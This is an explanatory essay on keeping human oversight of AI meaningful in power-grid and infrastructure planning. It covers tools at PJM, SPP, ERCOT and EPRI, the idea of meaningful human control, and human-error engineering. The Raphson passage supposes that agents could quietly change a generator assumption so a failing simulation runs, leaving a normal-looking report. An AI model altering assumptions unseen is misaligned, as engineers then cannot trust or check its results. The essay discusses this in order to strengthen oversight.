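# Meaningful human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure planning

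## Which infrastructure planning decisions does AI now inform?

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as electricity, gas, water, transport and data networks, whose failure would endanger people or disrupt society. Planning it means deciding, months to decades ahead, what to build, where, when and at what cost. Planners have used computer models for decades. A planning model is any model whose output informs such a decision, whether or not it uses AI. Utilities and grid operators have more recently begun using machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data) and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) in planning. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and question, reject or correct its output. How much those arrangements can achieve depends partly on where in the planning process the AI is used.

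### From forecast to construction

Suppose a growing city may outgrow its power lines by the mid-2030s. The grid operator starts with a demand forecast, which estimates how much electricity customers will use in each future year and how high demand will peak. The forecast is based on past consumption, weather, population, the economy and, lately, requests from data centres to connect. Utilities already use machine learning for this work. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, named demand forecasting as one of utilities' main uses of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a story about Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility that has partnered with Google to move towards AI-driven forecasting.

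Planners write several scenarios for an asset that will stand for forty years, because one forecast is not enough. For example, one scenario might assume that data centres arrive quickly and gas is cheap, and another that half of those data centres are never built. To compare scenarios, planners run each through a production cost model, which simulates hour by hour which power stations run and what that costs. These models are slow, so planners simplify them to get answers in time. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), a US research body that works with utilities, ran a competition on data from the Irish power system to test whether AI could speed up one part of the calculation and stay accurate. If it can, planners could run many more scenarios, with more operating detail in each.

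Planners also use network and investment models. A power-flow study takes one pattern of generation and demand and computes the voltage at every node of the grid and the flow on every line. The planner then removes a line or a generator, computes again, and looks for overloads. A capacity-expansion model searches over years or decades for the mix of new plants, storage and lines that meets demand at the lowest total cost of building and running, within any reliability or emissions limits the planner has set. A learned model can replace the full calculation with a quick approximation, or a language model can set up and run the existing software, which still performs the physical calculations. A reviewer needs to check whether a learned model's approximation holds for the particular grid, or, if a language model ran a trusted simulator, whether the inputs were correct.

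The planner narrows hundreds of runs to a handful of options, such as a new line, a rebuilt old one, a large battery, or a contract that pays customers to cut their use at peak. Software can do some of this sifting, and siting tools can rank routes and plots of land. The people who approve the plan usually never see the options dropped at this stage, so a screening tool can shape the outcome even if no one would call its output a decision.

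Planners then compare the cost of each remaining option with the fuel it saves and the outages it avoids. AI influences this step mostly indirectly, through the forecast and the simulated costs. People then decide whether to approve the project. At PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia, the PJM Board of Managers authorises changes in the scope and cost of projects in the regional transmission plan. Regulators and permitting authorities make their own decisions, and some now have AI tools that help draft the paperwork. Contractors then build the project. Water companies and road agencies follow much the same steps, using hydraulic models and traffic models respectively.

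### What is running and what is only announced

Most of the named tools from 2025 and 2026 concern one part of this process, the connection request. A developer who wants to connect a solar farm or a gas plant applies to the grid operator, whose engineers study how the project would affect the network and which upgrades it would need. Applications have piled up for years, and operators want to process them faster.

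PJM has the best-documented case. In April 2025, it announced a collaboration with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet (PJM, 2025). At the end of April 2026, PJM reported that 811 projects had applied in the first round of its reformed process, and that a tool called HyperQ was already helping staff by picking out sections of the application documents for further review (PJM, 2026). According to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article sponsored by Google, the tool flags errors and checks that applications meet the requirements, which range from technical schematics and proof of land ownership to company letterhead and ink signatures. An application can reach 6,000 pages, and according to the article, HyperQ does in minutes work that normally takes weeks.

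That is the vendor's account, and it covers reading documents, which is only the front end of the job. PJM itself has been more careful. In PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), from August, 715 of the 811 projects had qualified for study, each study was to take one to two years, and PJM was still going to evaluate the tool's impact over the whole round. PJM did not credit HyperQ with any of the 96 exclusions. More recently Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* described PJM and the utility Duke Energy as finding success with AI in parts of the connection process. So HyperQ is in service, PJM's people decide, and nobody has yet published a measured effect on how long a study takes. (It does steer attention, though. A reviewer who goes where the tool points may not open the pages it passed over.)

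The larger part of the PJM project is still a plan. Utility Dive reported at the launch that Tapestry would merge the dozens of databases and tools behind PJM's connection studies into a single model of the network for developers, planners and operators, and would roll it out in phases. Tapestry also has a planning tool in Chile, which, according to the Google-sponsored article, lets planners build hourly models reaching twenty years ahead. Such modeling is much closer to the core of planning than document review is.

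In June 2025 the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which coordinates the grid across 14 central US states, and the Japanese company Hitachi said they would build an AI system to cut the analysis time in connection studies by 80 percent. The American Public Power Association and Arkansas Business' *SPP, Hitachi Partner to Use AI to Speed Up New Power Connections* both reported the figure, which was a target set before the system existed. Constellation Research's *Southwest Power Pool building small AI factory to better simulate electric grid* (2025) gives late 2025 or early 2026 as the expected start of the first phase, which does not establish that the system works.

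SPP has become much faster, but most of the improvement seems to come from changes other than AI. Cathey, in *DISIS and CPP Update*, attributed SPP's ability to deliver a connection agreement within a year and a half to new policies, new processes and automation. Swierczek, in *GI Backlog AI, Automation, and Process Reform*, counted 24 group studies since 2022 covering 1,678 projects, with a combined capacity of six times SPP's peak demand, and expected future studies to average under twelve months. SPP and the companies that own the lines vetted the resulting grid upgrades, worth billions of dollars. Automation here can mean ordinary scripts that run the same simulation many times, and those figures don't separate out any contribution from machine learning.

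The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand, distinguishes unusually clearly between AI tools it already uses and those it might adopt. Its review of the technology, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), describes deployed forecasting tools that support grid operation. They estimate how full the grid's batteries are and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts average the output of seven machine-learning models, with an additional model for some extreme weather, and are made two hours, a day or a week ahead. The review lists planning uses under potential applications, and ERCOT called that list preliminary. One such use is a model to predict which generators now seeking a grid connection will be built. It would help planners judge the reserve margin, the spare capacity above expected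 peak demand.

ERCOT said adoption had been slow partly because engineers find the models hard to interpret. It also reported that much of the data was incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across departments. ERCOT had hired for experience in power systems, so few staff were ready to build or use machine-learning tools, and the same staff would have to judge what the tools produce. All the ERCOT work described here is research or preparation. The review came out of a research programme that, as Utility Dive reported when it began, also covers machine learning for optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest way to run power stations without overloading lines. Some months after the review, ERCOT (2025) announced a new data and AI organisation from January 2026. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), an article about connection planning, described ERCOT's joint work on machine learning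 with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Raphson, an AI assistant for grid studies that EPRI presented in March 2026, is the most ambitious of these planning tools and is still experimental. An engineer states an objective, and Raphson drafts a scope of work and submits it for approval. It then starts a group of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. The agents pull data from local files, configure batches of simulations, repair basic faults in the simulation models and write up the results for the engineer to review. Established simulation software does the electrical calculations. In one mode, each agent works until its memory is full, and a new one then continues the study with the same objective and the latest files.

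In this design, humans check the scope at the start and the results at the end, but repairs happen between those checks. If an agent gets a failing simulation to run by changing an assumption about a generator, the finished report could look normal, and the engineer would need a record of the change to notice it. EPRI has made decision-auditing one of the tool's design objectives, which suggests that its engineers see the problem. Utilities in general seem far from having such records. An expert told Wilden that most could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why, and Wilden reported that unauditable outputs are holding back wider use.

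In Britain, too, the use of AI across the energy system is "partial rather than systemic", according to *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026).

### How planning differs from operation

Much of the thinking about human control of machines comes from settings where people operate existing equipment, such as control rooms, cockpits and chemical plants. Planning is harder to oversee than operation in most respects, though it is easier in one.

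Having more time makes oversight easier for planners. They have months, and can rerun a study, ask a colleague or commission a second model, while a control-room operator may have seconds. But this advantage is shrinking. *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes a proposal that PJM prepared in November for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. It would cut the study of new generation and of service for large electricity users from two years to one. The time AI saves could go into closer scrutiny or earlier deadlines, and the goals PJM and SPP have published are about speed.

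Planning's biggest disadvantage compared with grid operations is poor feedback. When ERCOT's software predicts how full the batteries will be in two hours, the operator knows two hours later whether it was right, and after a few weeks has a fair sense of when to trust it. PJM expects demand to grow by up to 70 gigawatts by 2038. Nobody can check that forecast for years, and by then the people who made it may have left and the model will probably have been revised several times. Even then, the forecast will be hard to judge, because forecasts change what people build. If planners foresee a shortage and build enough to prevent it, a correct forecast may look wrong.

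Planning decisions are also harder to reverse than operating decisions. An operator who distrusts a recommendation can ignore it, or switch a line back in, but planners have no comparable way to undo a substation once the concrete is poured. They rely on gates, points before construction at which someone can still stop a project, and stopping becomes more expensive at each one. PJM, for instance, scheduled the release of its summer-peak network model for late August so that developers could see how their projects might affect the grid and decide whether to proceed or withdraw. Stopping a project can also be risky. PJM warns that demand is growing faster than supply and that this threatens reliability, and a line not started in 2026 will be very hard to complete by 2030.

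No single body makes the whole decision. In its annual report for 2025, PJM noted that once a project has its connection agreement, its timetable depends on permitting, supply chains and financing, which are outside PJM's jurisdiction. By August 2026 some 51 gigawatts of generation held signed agreements, but many of those projects were delayed or not being built. According to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*, the benefit of the newly cleared projects depends on what states, utilities and the big cloud-computing companies do next. Dividing the decision this way gives more people the chance to catch a mistake, but also gives each of them a reason to assume that someone earlier in the process already has.

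### Three forms of oversight

Writers on AI policy usually distinguish three ways of keeping a person involved. The strictest, usually called "human in the loop", requires a human to approve each output before anyone acts on it. Raphson comes closest to this among the tools above, because an engineer signs off the scope and reviews the results. Approving each output suits planning fairly well, since a study can wait a day for a signature, but it becomes difficult when there are thousands of outputs.

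A human can instead monitor the system as it works and intervene when something looks wrong ("human on the loop"). This arrangement suits a control room. In planning, intervening means halting a batch of simulations or sending a shortlist back, which causes little disruption as long as nothing has been built. It is harder to know when to intervene. If PJM's staff were to read only the passages that HyperQ picks out, they would have to sample the rest of the pages to learn what it misses.

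In the third form, "human in command", a person or an institution sets the terms of use by deciding which tasks the tool may perform, what data it may use, which tests it must pass first, what records must be kept, and when to withdraw it. PJM did something like this when it used HyperQ on application documents and committed to evaluating it over a full round. In practice, the three forms combine. For example, an engineer who approves a Raphson study works within terms set by someone else, including which faults in the grid model the agents may repair without approval.

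## What makes human control meaningful rather than nominal?

Human oversight is nominal when the reviewer has too little information, time, skill or authority to change the outcome. For example, an engineer can approve every study that an AI tool produces and still have little influence on the results if someone else has set the terms of the work. Meaningful human control, a phrase that comes from a dispute about weapons, requires that human reasons shape the outcome and that an identifiable, capable person is accountable for it.

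### From weapons to power grids

In March 2013 the British government told parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, thought this promise was too vague to mean much. The Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. The operator would need adequate information about the target and the likely effects, would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and would be accountable for the outcome. The group noted that some human always sets the parameters of a mission, but said that this alone was "clearly not sufficient". Article 36 (2015) later said that, at a minimum, control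 must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

Wood (2026) credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36 and traces its spread to medicine and driverless cars. The United Nations group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood considers mostly a change of label. *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues) extends the idea to recommender systems and automated decisions made too fast for people to monitor. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of grid and rail operators, cites it as a framework for designing AI assistants, though mainly for control rooms.

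### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners had a slogan and a short list of requirements, but no theory of what control was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied one based on the philosophy of moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who knows he ought to go outside to help someone in the street, but cannot, fails the responsiveness condition. Someone who has been indoctrinated may respond to reasons but fails the ownership condition, because the reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended "process" to include the machines and organisations through which people act, and made each condition necessary for meaningful human control.

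Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The whole system, people and software together, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the output would have been different if the reasons or facts had been different. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but someone noticed that most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. The classifier was relying on the snow and would have labelled a husky in a snowfield a wolf.

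Tracking does not specify whose reasons count. They may be a designer's or a legislator's rather than the operator's, and people can disagree about which ones are relevant. The reasons also do not have to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack is in control and therefore culpable.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in this case satisfies the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The condition is meant to work before anything goes wrong,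 by ensuring that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm. It also creates duties to check. For example, a pilot should find out before take-off whether the cockpit systems will allow a necessary manoeuvre, and the designers should make it possible to find out.

### A planner signs for a substation

Suppose a planner in the growing city must decide whether to approve a new substation. The existing one can carry 100 megawatts. An AI forecast puts peak demand in 2034 at 130 megawatts, 40 of which come from data centres that have applied to connect. Screening software compares ways to cover the 30-megawatt shortfall. It rules out a contract that would pay customers to cut their peak demand by 15 megawatts, because that would cover only half the shortfall. The planner receives three possible sites for the substation, with costs, and may reject all three.

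She wants a reliable supply and doesn't want customers to pay for equipment nobody needs. Whether the forecast tracks those reasons depends on what it learned. If it learned from years when nearly every applicant went on to use the connection, and developers now file the same project with several utilities, it tracks the number of applications filed, as the classifier tracked snow. Someone could check by giving it two equally large sets of applications, one from developers with land and financing and the other speculative. If it predicts 130 megawatts for both, it is insensitive to the difference she cares about.

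Tracing can fail here as it did with the weapon. The vendor's modellers know that the forecast is weak on data centres, but they regard it as advice and hold the utility responsible for how it is used. The planner knows she will have to answer for the substation, but she believes the forecast is better than it is.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, break the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain", a statement of the situations in which the system can work and those in which it ought to. The utility violates this if it applies a model made for household growth to data centres without anyone deciding that it may. People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The two don't match if the model's 130 megawatts for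 2034 is a cautious figure that demand has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, but the planner reads it as the most likely peak.

Another property is that nobody should have more authority than they are able to exercise, or more responsibility than authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final word on hiring but merely signs the software's recommendations. The remaining property is a link between what the system does and the people who decided that it should. Anyone making a morally significant choice about design or use must know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator must be able to trace any consequence back to the decisions that led to it. The investigator could not do this if no record showed who chose to count all 40 megawatts of data-centre demand.

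In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the overseer rather than the system. They assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and argue that a person does this effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Causal power** is the power to make a difference to the relevant part of the world. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The planner has it over the substation if her refusal stops the project. If management would simply find another signatory, she doesn't.
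- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. It need not be perfect. The planner lacks it if she sees the 130 megawatts but not the 40 inside it, or doesn't know what waiting two years would risk. Sterz and colleagues stress that understanding a system's inputs can matter as much as understanding its output.
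- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work so dull that attention drifts. A planner with a month for one substation is well placed, but the same planner with sixty near-identical approvals to clear by Friday may not be. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects this condition with job design, in particular with stimulating tasks and room for the overseer's own judgement.
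- **Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests their due weight. Malice violates this condition, but so can an ordinary conflict of roles. If the planner's own targets reward projects delivered on time, she has a reason not to look hard at the forecast. If she must write a report whenever she overrides the software and none when she agrees, she has another.

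On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a condition, but they doubt that anyone could meet the conditions for long without it. Whether real reviewers meet them is an empirical question, and critics of oversight policy such as Green are pessimistic.

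### Authority to refuse, without control

A planner can lack control over whether the city gets a substation it doesn't need, even if she is rested, honest and expert when she signs, has a month to decide, and can refuse without being overruled.

If only half of the data-centre demand arrives, the 2034 peak will be 110 megawatts and the shortfall will be 10, which the contract with customers could cover because it provides 15. But the contract isn't among the options she was given. The software ruled it out because the forecast counted every application in full, which put the shortfall at 30 megawatts. She can refuse all three sites, but on the figures she has, refusing would mean blackouts in 2034, so nothing in the documents gives her a good reason to use her veto.

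Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a much more extreme case of this kind from moral philosophy. A captain tells a man named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot all of them if Jim refuses. Jim chooses, but the responsibility traces back to the captain, who designed the choice. The planner's position resembles Jim's only in that someone else set her options. Nobody threatens her, and perhaps nobody intended to narrow her choice.

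In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how limiting people's options affects their sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched an autonomous delivery drone get into ten critical situations and had seven seconds in each to choose an action. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of six actions available. The last situation ended in a crash whatever they chose, so that everyone experienced a failure. People with one option felt less responsible than the rest, but the researchers found no significant difference between those with two options and those with six. Everyone could also reject all the available actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone.

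The participants were online volunteers with seconds to decide and nothing at stake, so the result applies only loosely to planners. Still, it suggests that feeling responsible is a poor measure of control, because people still feel it after losing most of their options. A planner choosing among three sites may feel that the decision is hers, even though whether to build at all was settled before she saw the file.

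The choice of objective can rule out options even earlier. In this example, the software looked for the cheapest way to cover one forecast shortfall. If someone had asked for the plan with the lowest expected cost across several demand scenarios, the answer might have been to sign the customer contract now and decide on the substation later. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), urged people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" to be explicit about what the human is supposed to control. In the weapons debate, the candidates included whole weapon systems and individual attacks. CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, on work by the philosopher Scott Robbins, lists training data, inputs and outputs among the candidates for AI in general. For planning, the list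 should also include the objective and the range of options, and control over final approval does not replace control over these.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for control at a distance, through decisions that other people made earlier, so the planner does not have to set every objective herself. Wood goes further and defends control entirely through limits set in advance, using the example of an office thermostat. It runs without supervision and has no information about a visitor whose illness makes a cold room dangerous. If the visitor suffers, Wood argues, the thermostat was still under its owner's control, and the owner failed to think ahead. Wood calls systems used in this way "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading".

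For planning, Wood seems closer to the truth than Article 36, which dismissed preset parameters, because people exercise most of their control over a forecast or a screening rule before it runs. The thermostat is an easy case, though, because its owner knows what 72 degrees Fahrenheit feels like. An analyst who tells the software to drop any option that fails to cover the whole shortfall may not know what that will exclude across hundreds of projects. If the analyst understands the rule's effects and accepts responsibility for them, the analyst has meaningful control. If not, the planner needs to see what the software dropped and be able to rerun the comparison with a different forecast or objective.

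Shortlists can help people choose. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability, and on some tasks people choose more accurately from that set than from the full range. But such guarantees depend on past cases with known answers, and planners have few such cases for assets that last forty years.

### Objections

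The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that the concept is too vague to regulate by. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, observe that states agree on keeping humans responsible for the use of lethal force but not on what this requires. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* finds that American alternatives such as "appropriate care" equally lack specific requirements. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, accept the point in a way, since they treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs collective definition. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their own conditions as deliberate, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different degrees of knowledge and power. But neither they nor Cavalcante Siebert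 and colleagues say how much is enough in a given setting.

A statute that required only "meaningful human control" would leave a utility guessing about how to comply. The conditions for such control work better for detecting failure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system is not under meaningful human control if it completely lacks any one of their properties, and an inspector can often establish a complete lack. An inspector can find that nobody recorded the screening rule, or that the signatory never saw the dropped options, without a theory of what would be sufficient for control. Regulators would still have to set thresholds for what counts as enough control in each kind of decision.

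A second difficulty is that many people contribute to a plan, which makes responsibility hard to trace. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a "problem of many things", since an outcome may also result from several interacting technologies. The substation plan involves a forecasting vendor, a data team, the analyst who wrote the screening rule, the planner, a board and a regulator. Tracing requires only that at least one of them had the necessary understanding and knew they were responsible. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to be fully responsible for the same risk at once. Records of who chose what, and named signatories like those in professional engineering, make it practicable to trace an outcome back to the people responsible.

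A record of who chose the screening rule is useful, but it doesn't prove that they understood it. Responsibility is harder to establish for a board. Sterz and colleagues define responsibility for individuals, and say only that someone could adapt the definition to groups. A board can approve a plan that each member assumed another had examined. The minutes will then list every member, but the decision can't be traced to anyone who examined the plan.

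The scapegoat objection is the most serious, because it implies that the remedy for the problem of many hands can itself do harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an earlier presentation of the idea, distinguishes it from simple scapegoating, arguing that automated systems deflect responsibility systematically.

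Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the plant's shutdown, and had made workers cut corners on valve tests.

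In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access. They could override the automatic safety system, but they did so based on false information and made things worse. Giving a human a veto over a planning model without the information to use it well risks the same failure, only more slowly. If half the substation's capacity is unused in 2040, an inquiry will find that the planner signed the approval and that the vendor labeled its forecast "advisory".

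People must not be held responsible for more than they have the authority to decide, or given authority over more than they are able to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that blaming people who lacked the relevant control is unfair and may also fail in court. A utility that wants its planner to answer for the substation therefore has to show her the data-centre assumption in the forecast and the contract that the screening rule discarded, and give her the means to rerun the comparison. If it won't, the responsibility belongs with whoever chose the forecast and the screening rule.

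## What does safety-critical engineering demand before it relies on a person?

A planner who can see the data-centre assumption in a forecast and rerun the comparison without it may still miss the mistake. When engineers who design chemical plants, reactors and aircraft rely on a person to catch a fault, they treat the person as a part of the system that sometimes fails. They estimate how often the person will fail and look for anything that could make the person and the machine fail together.

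### How much credit a human check earns

If a safety function in a hazardous plant's control system needs an operator to act, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts the operator as part of the safety system and as a significant contributor to its chance of failing. Even in a well-designed system, HSE assumes that the operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten. A plant that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may be able to claim one failure in a hundred, but no better.

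The engineering discipline behind these figures is functional safety. Its general standard, IEC 61508, sorts protective systems into four safety integrity levels according to how much they reduce a risk. Level 1, the lowest, starts at a tenfold reduction. IEC 61511 adapts the approach to process plants such as refineries. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a guide for inspectors, uses the same tenfold threshold. If a company claims that an alarm and the operator's response together reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten, inspectors will treat the pair as a low-integrity function. If the company claims more, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator switches all count as one safety system, which has to meet the full standard.

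*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article on the trade site Control.com, lists four conditions from industry guidelines for even the smaller claim. The person who responds can't be the person who caused the problem. They must have time to finish responding before harm occurs. They need a clear alarm, written steps and training, and the company needs evidence that they can respond in practice.

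Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, describes a plant where an operator might fail to switch to another storage sphere when one ran low. The plant had a level gauge and a low-level alarm, which it inspected every year as regulations required. The analysts did not count either as a safeguard, because the operator relied on that same gauge when deciding to switch, so the gauge was part of the cause. A separate transmitter with its own alarm could count, provided the operator acted quickly enough.

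The figures don't support giving a planner's signature the same tenfold credit. They apply to someone responding to an alarm, and HSE's guide excludes the reliability of people doing other tasks, such as design. A planner reading a forecast has no alarm and no written response to follow. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output despite evidence against it, is a reason to expect more than one miss in ten.

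### When the reviewer and the model share a mistake

Suppose, using invented figures, that a planning model is seriously wrong in 2 percent of studies and a reviewer misses 10 percent of serious errors. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to what misled the model, then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, so 0.2 percent of all studies are seriously wrong but pass review. Now suppose the same reviewer relies on the same model's data and explanation, so the errors look plausible in review and the reviewer misses half of them. Then 1 percent of all studies are seriously wrong but pass, five times as many as before.

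The share of studies that are wrong and still pass review is the probability that the model is wrong, multiplied by the probability that the reviewer misses the error *given that this model made it*. The second probability is easy to misestimate. If the model is wrong in 2 percent of studies, a utility that tests its reviewers on planted typing mistakes instead of the model's own errors may measure a 10 percent miss rate and conclude that only 0.2 percent of its studies are wrong and pass.

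In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several protections at once. In the substation example, the forecast includes 40 megawatts of data-centre applications, some of which developers have also filed with other utilities. A reviewer who checks the forecast against the utility's list of applications will correctly find 40 megawatts there too, but can't detect the error this way because the list includes the same applications.

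Suppose 200 of 10,000 studies are seriously wrong, and 89 of those 200 contain a fault in the shared data that nobody could detect from the file. The reviewer misses all 89 and a tenth of the other 111, or about 100 in total, which is half of the seriously wrong studies.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Seriously wrong studies that pass, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No review | 200 |
| One reviewer, using the model's data | 100 |
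| Two reviewers, both using the model's data | 90 |
| A reviewer who never has a lapse, using the model's data | 89 |
| One ordinary reviewer with independent data | 20 |

Different evidence removes four-fifths of the errors that one reviewer would otherwise pass, while a second signature or perfect concentration barely helps here. For the substation, that evidence could be land purchases, proof of financing, neighbouring utilities' lists of applicants, or meter readings from data centres that applied five years ago.

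The row with two reviewers is also too generous, because it assumes they don't influence each other. Nuclear engineers have long used a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) to allow for such influence. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe its five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, from zero to complete, each with its own equation. If a second reviewer working alone would miss a share *N* of errors, then under high dependence they miss (1 + *N*)/2 of the errors that the first reviewer missed. If *N* is 10 percent, they miss 55 percent. So if the first reviewer lets 20 errors through, an independent colleague would miss 2 of them, and a highly dependent one would miss 11.

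The 55 percent is a convention, and Yang and Park criticise how THERP's developers assigned the values behind the equations. A newer method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, starts without numbers. The analyst identifies what connects two human failures and decides whether they are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. A utility could do the same for a model and its reviewer by listing what they share, such as data, the vendor's explanation, or a manager who wants the project approved.

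HSE recommends diversity in protective equipment, meaning different technology, manufacturers or software. It also considers whether the equipment shares power supplies, maintenance procedures or staff. By that standard, a second forecast from another vendor adds little if both vendors use the same list of applications.

### What automation leaves people to do

A reviewer who has lost the skill to interpret independent evidence can't use it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation can cause this loss of skill. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but people still have to do the parts that the designers couldn't automate. In the process plants the paper discussed, this meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. But skills fade without practice, and people learn how a process behaves only by working with it and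 seeing the results. Operators are therefore out of practice when they have to take over, which is also when the job is harder than usual.

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. The same could happen in planning. Many planners who can spot a bad forecast learned to do so by building forecasts, and a recruit who only reviews them may not learn how.

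Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Presumably, people can also sign studies without noticing what is in them. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her warning applies directly to EPRI's experimental assistant Raphson, whose agents repair faults in simulation models before an engineer sees the results.

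Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and takes more into account, the operator can't verify those decisions one by one. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Planners are somewhat better off because they have time for a second calculation, but nobody can repeat by hand a search through thousands of combinations of plants and lines. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they can understand, even when those are less efficient. For a utility, this might mean choosing a slightly less accurate forecast whose workings its planners can examine.

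How exposed a planner is to all this depends on how much the software does. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. At level 1 the person does everything. At the next levels the computer offers a full set of options (2), narrows them to a few (3), suggests one (4), and carries it out if the person approves (5). Above that, the person has a limited time to veto the action (6), or learns of it only afterwards (7), only on request (8), or only if the computer decides to report it (9). At level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person.

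The planner who receives three possible sites is at level 3, but has less control than that single rating suggests, because the customer contract disappeared in the step from level 2 to level 3. Sheridan later helped to develop a version of the scale that rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. On that version, the substation decision is highly automated in analysis and entirely manual in action.

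All of this treats people as a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects, arguing that human variability is indispensable and that few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work without it. A miss rate doesn't count the problems a reviewer catches without being told to look for them. For example, she might recognise a developer's name from a neighbouring utility's list. A review procedure that fixes every step would make her more consistent, but it might also stop her from making that connection.

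### The substation as a control loop

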